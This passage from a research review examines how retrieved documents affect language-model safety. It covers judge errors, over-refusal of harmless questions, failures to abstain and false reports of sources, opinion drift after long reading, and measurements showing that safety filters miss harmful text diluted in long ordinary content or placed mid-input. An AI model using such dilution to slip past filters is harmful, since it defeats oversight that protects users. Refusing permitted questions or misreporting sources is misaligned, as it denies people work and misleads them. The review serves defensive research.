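Random errors by the judge make the loss look smaller if they occur at the same rates with and without documents. If the judge catches a share *s* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, the measured change is (*s* − *f*) times the true change. With *s* at 80% and *f* at 5%, a real rise of 10 points in unsafe answers would be measured as 7.5.

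The sceptic's argument depends on judges making more mistakes when documents are present, and there is some evidence that one judge does. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the answers from their main experiment. It wrongly flagged 7–9% of harmless answers when the model had no page and 21–25% when it had fetched one. (GPT-4o's scores presumably determined which answers were harmless.) Such a judge would make a model seem less safe with documents even if the documents had no effect on its safety.

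An and colleagues used an earlier version, Llama Guard 2, as their only judge of answers. Without documents, nearly all of Llama-3-8B's responses were plain refusals, which are hard to misjudge. With documents, it gave more substantial answers, so there were more chances for the judge to label a harmless answer unsafe. Some of the 7.9% of answers labelled unsafe with safe documents may therefore have been harmless. An and colleagues looked at a sample and describe some answers that were in fact unsafe, so the labels weren't all wrong, but it is unknown how many were.

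Other results are less exposed to this problem. The overall pattern in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark was much the same whichever filter they used, and their accuracy measure doesn't depend on the filters. Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o for their own scores, and it agreed with human raters (κ = 0.74) almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.79). Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored about 800 answers, and the two models agreed 92% of the time on whether an answer was harmful enough to count as a successful attack. That agreement is high enough to trust an 18-point rise in the small open models, but it is less reassuring for a 1-point difference in o4-mini.

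### Refusals of harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* tested this with bundles of three, five or seven passages in 15 arrangements, from all harmless to all harmful. The questions covered medicine, chemistry, computer security, law, finance and a general category. An LLM judge counted how often the models declined the harmless questions.

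Llama-3.1-8B declined 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B declined 4.7%. Harmless passages alone had little effect on Llama's refusals, but its refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. A single harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled the refusal rate. Llama was most likely to decline questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

This appears to support the sceptic, because harmless text had little effect and harmful text made a model more cautious. However, every question came with passages, so the study compares one set of passages with another and has no baseline without retrieval. The harmful passages were also far more blatant than what a retriever would usually find in an encyclopaedia, because they came from collections of answers to harmful requests. An and colleagues judged very few of their Wikipedia document sets unsafe,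 so this kind of over-refusal should be fairly rare in a well-kept collection.

The same Llama model also accurately answered far more of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's harmful questions when it had an oracle document. Across these two studies, then, harmful text went with more refusals of harmless questions and more answers to harmful ones. An operator who looked only at the total number of refusals might see no change, even though the model had become worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

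Another possible explanation is that both studies told the model to use only the documents provided. Given harmful passages, a model with no safety training that followed this instruction exactly would answer harmful questions and find no answers to harmless ones. The over-refusal study also counts indirect refusals, so some of Llama's 53.4% may be failures to find the answer.

This can't easily explain why the rate varied so much by subject, unless the passages on chemistry were also less useful. Qwen's low rate with the same bundles is ambiguous, since Qwen may have ignored the instruction and answered from its own knowledge. Sorting the refusals by reason, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did, would show how much of the over-refusal came from caution.

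## Whether retrieved text makes models less ready to admit ignorance

An honest assistant should decline to answer a harmless question when the documents lack the answer, but retrieved text may make models do this less often. With harmful requests, the same behaviour makes refusal tests harder to interpret, because a model may decline only for lack of an answer and not because of the harm.

### Four different failures

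Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the university wants, and whether a certain grade average is enough. The assistant's documents cover only the first two points. It could go wrong in at least four ways, which people often lump together as "hallucination":

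- It gives a wrong answer. For example, the documents contain last year's test score and the assistant repeats it accurately.
- It fails to abstain, and guesses a minimum grade.
- It credits a claim to a source that doesn't support it, by presenting that grade as part of the university's documents. This is a failure even if the grade happens to be right.
- It gives a false report of what it read, such as claiming to have checked a web page that it never opened.

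A wrong answer isn't dishonest in itself, but a failure to abstain bears on honesty when the model presents a guess as knowledge. The last two always bear on honesty, because they mislead the student about where the answer came from. False reports matter most with agents, which may fail to mention that a file was missing. Most experiments with retrieved passages measure wrong answers and failures to abstain.

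### Sufficient context

To judge whether a model should have abstained, a tester first has to know whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage that only places him in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

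The label depends only on the question and the passages, so it can be assigned without knowing the true answer. A passage that contains an error can therefore be labeled sufficient. If a model repeats the error, its answer is wrong but does not count as a failure to abstain.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro do the labelling, after checking that it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then sorted models' answers into correct, wrong and abstaining. These are the shares of questions on which three models abstained:

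| Model | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, and so more likely to answer wrongly when it should abstain. But the figures cover all questions, including ones the passages answer, where fewer abstentions are an improvement.

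A rough bound helps here. In Musique, one of their three question sets, 55.4% of questions had insufficient context. Suppose the figures in the table are for Musique, and that every abstention with passages fell on one of those questions. Gemini would then have abstained on at most

18.6 / 55.4 ≈ 34%

of the questions that the passages didn't settle, after abstaining on all of them without passages. Useful passages can't explain that drop. For Claude the same sum gives 94%, so nearly all of its drop could have been appropriate.

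Models shouldn't always abstain when the context is insufficient. They answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they could answer without the passages, the passages supplied a piece of information they lacked, or they could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. But on these questions they still tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### One question and three responses

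A cleaner test uses facts that neither the passages nor the model can contain. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds such a test from the video game Minecraft, which keeps gaining new features. The retriever searched the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The paper tested 27 models on 700 questions that those pages could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later.

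In one of the 300, a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retriever returns five passages, which list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but not copper. The true answer is 4. Three models responded as follows:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It wrote that the context did not contain the answer and listed only the other materials.
- Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, wrote that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points. It then offered the figure for golden armour.
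- Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 points. It did this without passages, and abstained when it had them.

Only the first response counts as a correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues call the second a premise denial. Qwen treated the lack of any mention of copper armour as proof that it does not exist. A player who owns the item would notice the mistake, but a program that acts on the answer might not.

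Studies score such responses differently. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to treat "pointing out the issues in the user's questions" as a form of abstention, so some premise denials could count as successes. The retrieval results in DeclineCraft hold under either rule.

Those results point in the opposite direction from the 2024 figures. One round of retrieval raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations, where a configuration is one model with its reasoning mode on or off. The most likely reason for the difference is that Thakur and colleagues measured abstention only on questions that nobody could answer from the material, while the 2024 figures included answerable ones. The starting points also differed, since Gemini 1.5 Pro already abstained every time without passages, so its rate could only fall. A list of four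 other materials may also make it easier to notice that copper is missing.

More retrieval undid part of this gain. When models could ask for up to two more rounds of passages, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 configurations, to an average of 46.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered abstention.

Thakur and colleagues also kept the number of passages at five and improved the search by rewriting the query and reordering the results by relevance. Correct abstention fell in all 12 models they tested, so quantity isn't the whole explanation. Passages that match the question better but still lack the answer seem to make a model readier to answer. Relevance appears to matter for abstention as it does for refusal, although the two tasks are quite different.

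Newer and larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. Reasoning didn't help much either. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none, mostly because models denied the premise instead of abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out necessary information. A model can detect in its reasoning that information is missing and still give a definite answer.

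### Irrelevant and incomplete passages

Clearly irrelevant passages make models more ready to admit ignorance. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 on thirty questions, each with a relevant, an incomplete or an irrelevant passage, using four prompts. With irrelevant passages, GPT-4.1 chose "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs and Mistral did so in all 120.

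The incomplete passages were a harder test because they were on the right subject but lacked the sentence with the answer. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 22 of the 30 questions when the passage was relevant and to 19 when it was incomplete. The missing sentence evidently made much more difference to Mistral, which went from 19 definite answers to 8.

These models could abstain unusually easily because every question was multiple choice and included "I don't know" as an option. Three of the four prompts also asked for honesty about certainty. Only six of the questions were about facts or had no known answer; the others concerned preferences, morals and leading opinions. Di Scala and colleagues didn't test the models without passages, so their study can't show whether retrieval raised or lowered abstention.

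Small models can also do well when the passages are related to the question, if they are told to abstain. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models five highly ranked passages that did not contain the answer. Told to abstain when the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions, though adding a planted false passage raised that rate sharply. Each response had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which may have reminded the models that they could abstain.

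Real questions often fall between these cases, because the documents answer only part of them. Mohammadi tested this with 30 combinations of three-part questions and short reference texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to answer only from the material and point out what it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, so the models could avoid most unsupported claims but didn't do so by default.

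The instruction was less effective against overstatement. According to one text, *most* programmes require a score of 6.5, but the answer gave 6.5 as the required score. This is the third kind of failure, a claim credited to a source that doesn't support it. A user is unlikely to notice it because the rest of the answer is accurate.

The measured rate of overstatement depends on the judge. With the instruction in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged added or overstated claims in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, flagged 17% and 19%. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with Haiku on 20 and Sonnet on 22. With so few cases and only one human labeller, one can conclude at most that overstatement persists despite the instruction.

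Models can also abstain too readily. The same instruction led Llama to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the text did cover. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B declined despite having enough information in 12% of cases, and that smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to do so too.

### Longer documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest measurement of invented answers, covering 35 open models. Software generated a set of fictional facts and wrote documents from them, so Roig knew exactly what the documents did and didn't contain. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document, so any specific answer to them was invented.

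Only 11 of the models could take all three document lengths. These are their rates of invented answers, each at the sampling setting that gave the lowest rate:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
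| Average of 11 models | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

All 11 models invented more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though the increase for Qwen3 4B was less than a percentage point. Two GLM models account for much of the average rise. Without them, the average still rises from 26.3% to 34.8%.

Roig also points out that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. This is partly because the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not among the 11 tested at that length. Of the 26 models tested at both of the shorter lengths, 19 invented more at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 and seven invented less. The seven include some very weak models, but also GLM 4.7, which fell from 16.3% to 10.4% before rising to 46.7% at 200,000 tokens.

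In Roig's earlier study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next appeared to be an exception, with its rate falling from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000. Roig attributed the fall to having too few questions at the short length. When the model was retested with more questions, its rate rose slightly with length instead.

The longer contexts also contained more documents of the same kind, so a model asked about a person who doesn't exist had more similar people to confuse them with. The results therefore apply well to a company that gives a model more and more of its files, but they don't show that unrelated padding would have the same effect. Roig tested no closed models.

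### Reading and stated opinions

Reading long texts can also change a model's stated opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to support or oppose statements on political subjects such as gun control. The models then read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and answered again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0%.

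The changes were smaller when the models did their own web research, ranging from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues note that research agents tend to keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. GPT-5's 1.7% suggests that most of its 13.5% change after reading wasn't due to chance variation between runs.

The models' stated opinions generally moved towards the politics of the text. With conservative texts, more reading led to more change, while with progressive ones the change came early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

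The researchers blanked out the sentences closest to the survey topics to find out which ones were responsible. In a small test with three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers when given the full versions, and between 83% and 90% when up to 200 sentences per topic were blanked out. The researchers conclude that overall framing matters more than specific information. But a political book has the same slant in many other sentences, so blanking out these ones removes more of the topic than of the point of view.

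A changed opinion isn't necessarily dishonest. People change their minds after reading, and a model may treat a question that follows a long book as being about the book. But the answer is misleading if a user takes it for the model's settled view.

There is less evidence on whether reading passages makes models agree with users more. Di Scala and colleagues had users with opposite views ask the same leading questions, and found no contradictions in the answers. But being able to answer "I don't know" made it easy to avoid taking sides, and the study had no comparison without passages. GPT-5 changed over half of its answers after ten rounds of debate with another model, but that model was trying to persuade it.

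### The objection that retrieval improves accuracy

Retrieval usually increases the number of correct answers, as it did for Joren and colleagues. But correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so wrong answers can also increase if abstentions fall. This weakens the argument that more correct answers make up for a few missed abstentions.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. Without retrieved passages, it gets 30 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 60. With passages, it gets 55 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy rises by 25 points, but it gives more than twice as many wrong answers, and the share of its answers that are correct falls from 75% to 69%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

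A model's skill at finding facts also poorly predicts whether it will admit that a fact is missing. In Roig's tests at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B scored 91% and 90% at extracting facts from documents, but GLM invented answers to 3% of the questions about missing facts, and Llama invented answers to about half.

Passages can even turn correct answers into wrong ones. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions about common misconceptions. The model answered 74 correctly without passages, but got 28 of those 74 wrong when given unaltered Wikipedia passages chosen to match the correct answers. The net loss may be smaller than 28, because this count leaves out any gains on the other 26 questions. Some of the 74 correct answers may also have been lucky guesses that the model would not have repeated.

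### Training models to abstain

Joren and colleagues tried the simplest training method, which is to replace some answers in the training data with "I don't know", but their models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Two methods from 2026 instead account for what the model knows and how reliably it answers.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, sort training questions into four cases. They test the model's own knowledge by sampling several answers without passages, and use GPT-4o to check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. Each case has a preferred response:

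| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Give the answer | Give the answer from memory |
| Model doesn't know it | Give the answer from the passages | "I don't know" |

The model then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the last case, ERA treats any failure to abstain as an error. The rejected responses include even the correct answer, because the model could only have reached it by luck.

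ERA also gives extra weight to training examples where the two sources conflict. Small added components estimate, once with the passages and once without, how far the evidence supports an answer. Each estimate consists of a belief that the answer is supported (*s*), a belief that it is unsupported (*u*) and a remainder for uncertainty (*v*), which sum to 1. With subscript *m* for the estimate from memory and *r* for the one with retrieved passages, the conflict and the weight are:

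κ = *s*ₘ*u*ᵣ + *u*ₘ*s*ᵣ

weight = 1 + γκ(1 − *v*ᵣ)

where γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If memory gives 0.7 for supported and 0.1 for unsupported, and the passages give 0.1 and 0.8, then κ is 0.57. With γ = 1 and *v*ᵣ = 0.1, the example counts about one and a half times as much as usual. The last factor keeps the weight close to 1 when the estimate with the passages is itself uncertain.

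Shin and colleagues compared ERA with DTA, an earlier method that trains on similar cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, ERA abstained on 75.9% of the questions that neither source could answer, against 59.6% for DTA. With Qwen3-8B, it abstained on only 40.8% of them, against 47.6% for DTA. ERA still had a higher overall score with Qwen, mostly because it correctly answered many more of the answerable questions (62.2% against 43.6%).

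Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses to each question and receives a reward for each. With their default settings, the reward for an answer is

2*y* − 1 − 0.5(*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities it gave to the words it produced. A wrong answer scores about −1.05 at a confidence of 0.3 and −1.41 at 0.9, so a confident mistake costs more.

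The reward for "I don't know" depends on how well the model does when it does answer the same question. From those other attempts, the method calculates *q*, the probability that the model's true accuracy on the question is below one half, and gives abstentions a reward of

0.5(2*q* − 1)

If one of six attempted answers is right, *q* is about 0.94 and the reward for abstaining is 0.44; if five are right, the reward is −0.44. The model learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling in advance what it knows.

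All the trained models and the comparison models received the same five Wikipedia passages per question. The published scores make it possible to work out how Llama3-8B's responses divided on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
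| TruthRL, with fixed rewards | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

The second row shows why models guess. Training that rewards only correct answers never rewards abstaining, so the model almost stops doing it. CalibraRL cut wrong answers to a third of the prompt-only level and lowered correct answers by one percentage point. But the second row also shows that the same model could learn to answer almost half of the questions correctly, so many of CalibraRL's abstentions were probably on questions it could have answered.

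Confidence also became a better guide to correctness, with the average gap between the two shrinking by 30.8% across two models and three question sets. The benefits carried over only partly to new kinds of question. After training on trivia, the model gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, where it had to combine facts from several passages. Zhang and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They always supplied passages, so their results show that developers can train models to decline to answer when given retrieved passages, but not how much retrieval had weakened that tendency.

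## Whether safety filters still catch harm surrounded by ordinary text

When retrieved text weakens a model's refusals, a safety filter may still block the request or the answer. But most filters are themselves language models, and their developers trained and tested them mainly on short texts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how adding a few Wikipedia passages to a request affects a filter's verdict. *LongGuard* tested much longer inputs, up to about 32,000 words.

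### What the filter receives

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for a filter: the user's input, the retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, the model's tool calls and the output. Input and output filters are the most common.

An input filter should need only the user's request, but a filter attached to the model call may check the whole prompt, including the retrieved documents. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells users of its filter that a RAG application may need to check the user's input without the search results. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how to mark the request so that the filter checks only that part, which also costs less. This works through AWS's developer tools but not its web console. A company can also check the request before retrieval begins, as AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* suggests.

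An output filter often judges an answer together with the question, which may still have the documents attached. Sometimes nobody can separate the harmful text from the rest in advance, as when a user pastes in a long file containing a harmful request, or the model writes a long answer with one harmful paragraph.

### A few retrieved passages

She et al. tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, two general-purpose OpenAI models that they prompted to act as filters. They ran each filter on 6,795 harmful queries twice, once with the query alone and once with the five best-matching Wikipedia passages added. They tested output filters on 54,179 answers from eight models, keeping each answer the same in both runs and adding the passages only to the question.

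Harmless passages shouldn't change the verdict on a harmful query. The flip rate measures how often they do:

flip rate = changed verdicts / all cases

It doesn't require knowing which verdict was right. A negative flip is a change from a right verdict to a wrong one, and a positive flip is the reverse.

The input filters changed 10.9% of their verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24%, and 72% of the flips were negative. Since every query was harmful, each negative flip was a newly missed query and each positive flip a newly caught one. If *n* is the negative share of a filter's flips, then

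change in miss rate = flip rate × (2*n* − 1)

Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the queries when ordinary text surrounded them. About 90% of those changes were from harmful to safe, so the share of queries it missed rose by about 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five filters was 7.3 points, and Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that.

The output filters changed 8.4% of their verdicts. The answers had no labels, so She and colleagues judged a sample of 150 changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. They conclude that documents often make output filters miss harmful content, but some of the new errors were false alarms. They also judged 50 changed verdicts on answers to harmless queries, for a total of 200. Of these, 93 went from "safe" to "unsafe", but only 73 of the 200 were corrections, so at least 20 of the 93 were harmless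 answers wrongly flagged.

The input filters also changed about 14% of their verdicts on 1,569 harmless queries, many of which resemble harmful ones. Only 33% of those flips introduced mistakes, while the rest corrected verdicts of "unsafe". Most flips on harmful queries also went towards "safe", but those were mistakes. She and colleagues suggest that filters may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content. If so, adding documents acts partly like raising the threshold for flagging a query. A company could lower the threshold to compensate, but that wouldn't fix the flips from "safe" to "unsafe".

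Telling the filters to ignore the passages helped only a little. It lowered the flip rate in three of the five input filters and all five output filters, but a larger share of the remaining flips was negative in four of the input filters. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, but GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. When the request is easy to separate from the documents, it is simpler not to send the documents to the filter.

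### One passage or ten

Adding a single retrieved passage caused most of the changes in verdict. GPT-oss-20B, the least stable output filter, changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight. She et al. conclude that the amount of text is unlikely to be the main cause.

However, the extra passages did much more damage to Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 than the flip rate alone suggests, because a larger share of the flips on harmful queries became negative. For Llama Guard 4, that share rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten, so the net number of newly missed queries per 100 flips rose from about 10 to 89. For Llama Guard 3, the net number rose from about 1 to 50.

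The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect that varied by filter. As input filters, Llama Guard 3 and the two GPT-oss models changed fewer verdicts with random passages than with relevant ones, while Llama Guard 4 and, to a lesser degree, Llama Guard 2 changed more. As output filters, all the models except GPT-oss-120B changed slightly fewer verdicts with random passages. Switching to a dense retriever made verdicts change less often in most cases, but a substantial number still changed.

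### Up to 32,000 words

*LongGuard* covers 15 filter configurations, some of which are strict and loose settings of the same filter. The researchers placed each short, labelled text from 17 safety benchmarks among Wikipedia passages, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They had first removed any Wikipedia passage that at least one of several filters flagged as unsafe.

If the harmful text has |*x*| words and the whole input has *L*, the harmful share is

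*s* = |*x*| / *L*

If 100 words in a 32,000-word input are harmful, the harmful share is about 0.3%. Dilution is the fall in this share as ordinary text accumulates.

Adding ordinary text makes the input longer and the harmful share smaller at the same time, so either could cause a filter to fail. To separate them, the researchers made a second set of inputs in which the harmful text repeats until it fills the whole length. The input still grows, but nothing dilutes the harm. These are the average shares of harmful inputs that the filters caught:

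| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text among ordinary text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Harmful text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If the second row shows the effect of length alone, dilution accounts for the other 33 points, or about two thirds of the loss. This division is rough because a text repeated hundreds of times is itself unusual. The repetition may make the harm easier to detect, which would hide some of the effect of length, or it may cause errors in a filter that has never processed such an input.

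The filters did not become more suspicious of harmless inputs as they got longer. The share they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points on average. At the greatest length they flagged about a quarter of the harmful inputs and 12% of the harmless ones, so an alarm told an operator fairly little. (Some of that 12% consists of unreadable verdicts, which the study counts as errors.)

The averages conceal a very wide spread. These are the detection rates for six of the configurations:

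| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

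A company that tested only short texts might have chosen WildGuard over GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. WildGuard's performance collapsed partly because formatting failures made about 40% of its verdicts unreadable at the greatest length. Software could treat unreadable verdicts as detections of harm, but it would then also block many harmless inputs.

Other kinds of ordinary text had a similar effect. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, detection in six of the filters fell by 41 points with chat transcripts, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text.

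On-topic filler weakened the filter slightly less than random filler did, by about 2 to 4 points depending on length. The researchers suggest that text on a risky subject keeps the filter sensitive to risk. The pattern is nearly reversed in answering models, whose refusals weaken more with on-topic text. A company therefore can't assume that text which leaves its model's refusals intact will also leave its filter intact.

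### From attention to a missed verdict

The researchers then measured attention in six of the filters from the last token of the input, where a filter produces its verdict. From the shortest inputs to the longest, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3 to 5, while the share on ordinary text rose. The longest inputs were 128 times as long as the shortest, so the filters still gave the harmful text far more attention than it would have received if attention were spread evenly.

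The next step in the chain is the margin between the filter's scores for its two possible verdicts:

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

A filter labels an input "unsafe" when its margin is positive. The average margin on harmful inputs shrank in all six filters, and in several, the margins of many harmful inputs fell below zero, so the filter passed them. When the harmful text filled the whole input, neither attention nor the margin declined in this way, so dilution of attention can't explain the smaller loss that came with length alone. *LongGuard* suggests that this loss may come from inputs longer than a filter was built for.

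Across filters and lengths, attention also correlated with margin (0.65), and margin with detection (0.83), after a correction for length. These correlations could have another common cause, so the researchers intervened directly on inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, where the six filters caught 47.8% of the harmful texts.

Hiding everything except the harmful text raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing the filters an equal amount of random ordinary text instead lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input doesn't help unless the harmful part remains. Because the filters flagged nearly a quarter of these inputs with no harmful text visible, some of the original detections were probably false alarms that happened to fall on harmful inputs.

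In another test, the researchers selected the 5% of attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) that most consistently gave more attention to harmful text than to filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the harmful text by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. This is good evidence that attention is part of the cause. But the increase is less than a third of the gain from hiding the ordinary text, so these heads don't account for most of the loss.

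### Why the two studies seem to disagree

She and colleagues found that extra documents changed few additional verdicts, while *LongGuard* found that adding text could nearly disable a filter. The main difference is the amount of text. Suppose a harmful query has 15 words and each Wikipedia passage has 170, which is roughly 1,000 characters:

| Ordinary text added | Total words | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
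| None | 15 | 100% |
| One passage | 185 | 8.1% |
| Five passages | 865 | 1.7% |
| Ten passages | 1,715 | 0.9% |
| Filler to *LongGuard*'s maximum | 32,768 | 0.05% |

Adding the first passage cuts the harmful share of the input by more than half, which may be why it causes most of the flips. Even with ten passages, an input is only about a twentieth as long as the longest input in *LongGuard*.

Detection also depends on where the harmful text appears. *LongGuard* placed it at five positions, and filters caught it more often at the beginning or end than in the middle. For harmful requests, the gap grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. In the prompts that She and colleagues used, the query comes after the passages, close to where the filter outputs its classification.

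Position may also explain why Llama Guard 3 looks fairly steady in one study but lost 28 points by 1,024 words in the other. The studies also used different harmful texts, so comparing them can't establish whether position explains the difference. In both studies, ordinary text pushed filters towards "safe". The growing share of negative flips in Llama Guard 3 and 4 looks like an early stage of the failure that *LongGuard* measured.

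### Checking the text in chunks

If dilution is the main problem, a filter should do better when it checks the input in pieces. Chunked detection splits an input of *L* words into segments of *W* words (*L* / *W* segments, rounded up), runs the filter on each one, and flags the whole input if the filter classifies any segment as unsafe. A harmful 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,000-word input but 39% of a 256-word segment that contains all of it.

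*LongGuard* tested a version that chooses the segment size based on the input's length. Across six filters, this version raised the average F1 score from 65 to 82. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a filter flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.) Llama Guard 3 gained 27 points, while PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained 2. The filters processed 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

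The larger problem is false alarms, which rose from 17% to 29% of harmless inputs. Every segment gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If each segment independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 27% for 64 segments and 92% for 512. The measured rates at the greatest length were 35% with 64 segments of 512 words and 75% with 512 segments of 64 words. Many of the harmless test texts came from collections designed to look harmful, so everyday requests would probably cause fewer false alarms. But the researchers had removed Wikipedia passages that filters tended to flag, and a company's own documents would not have been screened this way.

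Sharpening the attention of the selected heads takes fewer resources. It raised the average F1 score to 76, with a false alarm rate of 22%, but it requires access to the filter's internals.

Chunking also fails when the verdict depends on parts of the text that are far apart. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a filter that compares a language model's internal activity on a new text with its activity on 100 labelled examples. The part of the filter that uses internal activity had an AUROC of 0.55 on naturally long texts, compared with 0.74 on short ones. AUROC is the probability that the filter rates a random harmful text as riskier than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

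Dilution was probably not the main cause, because the harm ran through the whole text and was about equally detectable at the beginning, middle and end. The labelled examples were all short, and adding a separate set of long ones raised the score to 0.72. Scoring the text at intervals of 256 tokens raised it further, to 0.83.

The same method lowered the score on long inputs from 0.61 to 0.56 when the task was to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage. The score fell because the answer came at the end and the earlier readings could not take it into account. A harmful plan whose steps are scattered through a long document could cause a similar problem, although Ronchetti did not test that.

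### Filters designed for long inputs

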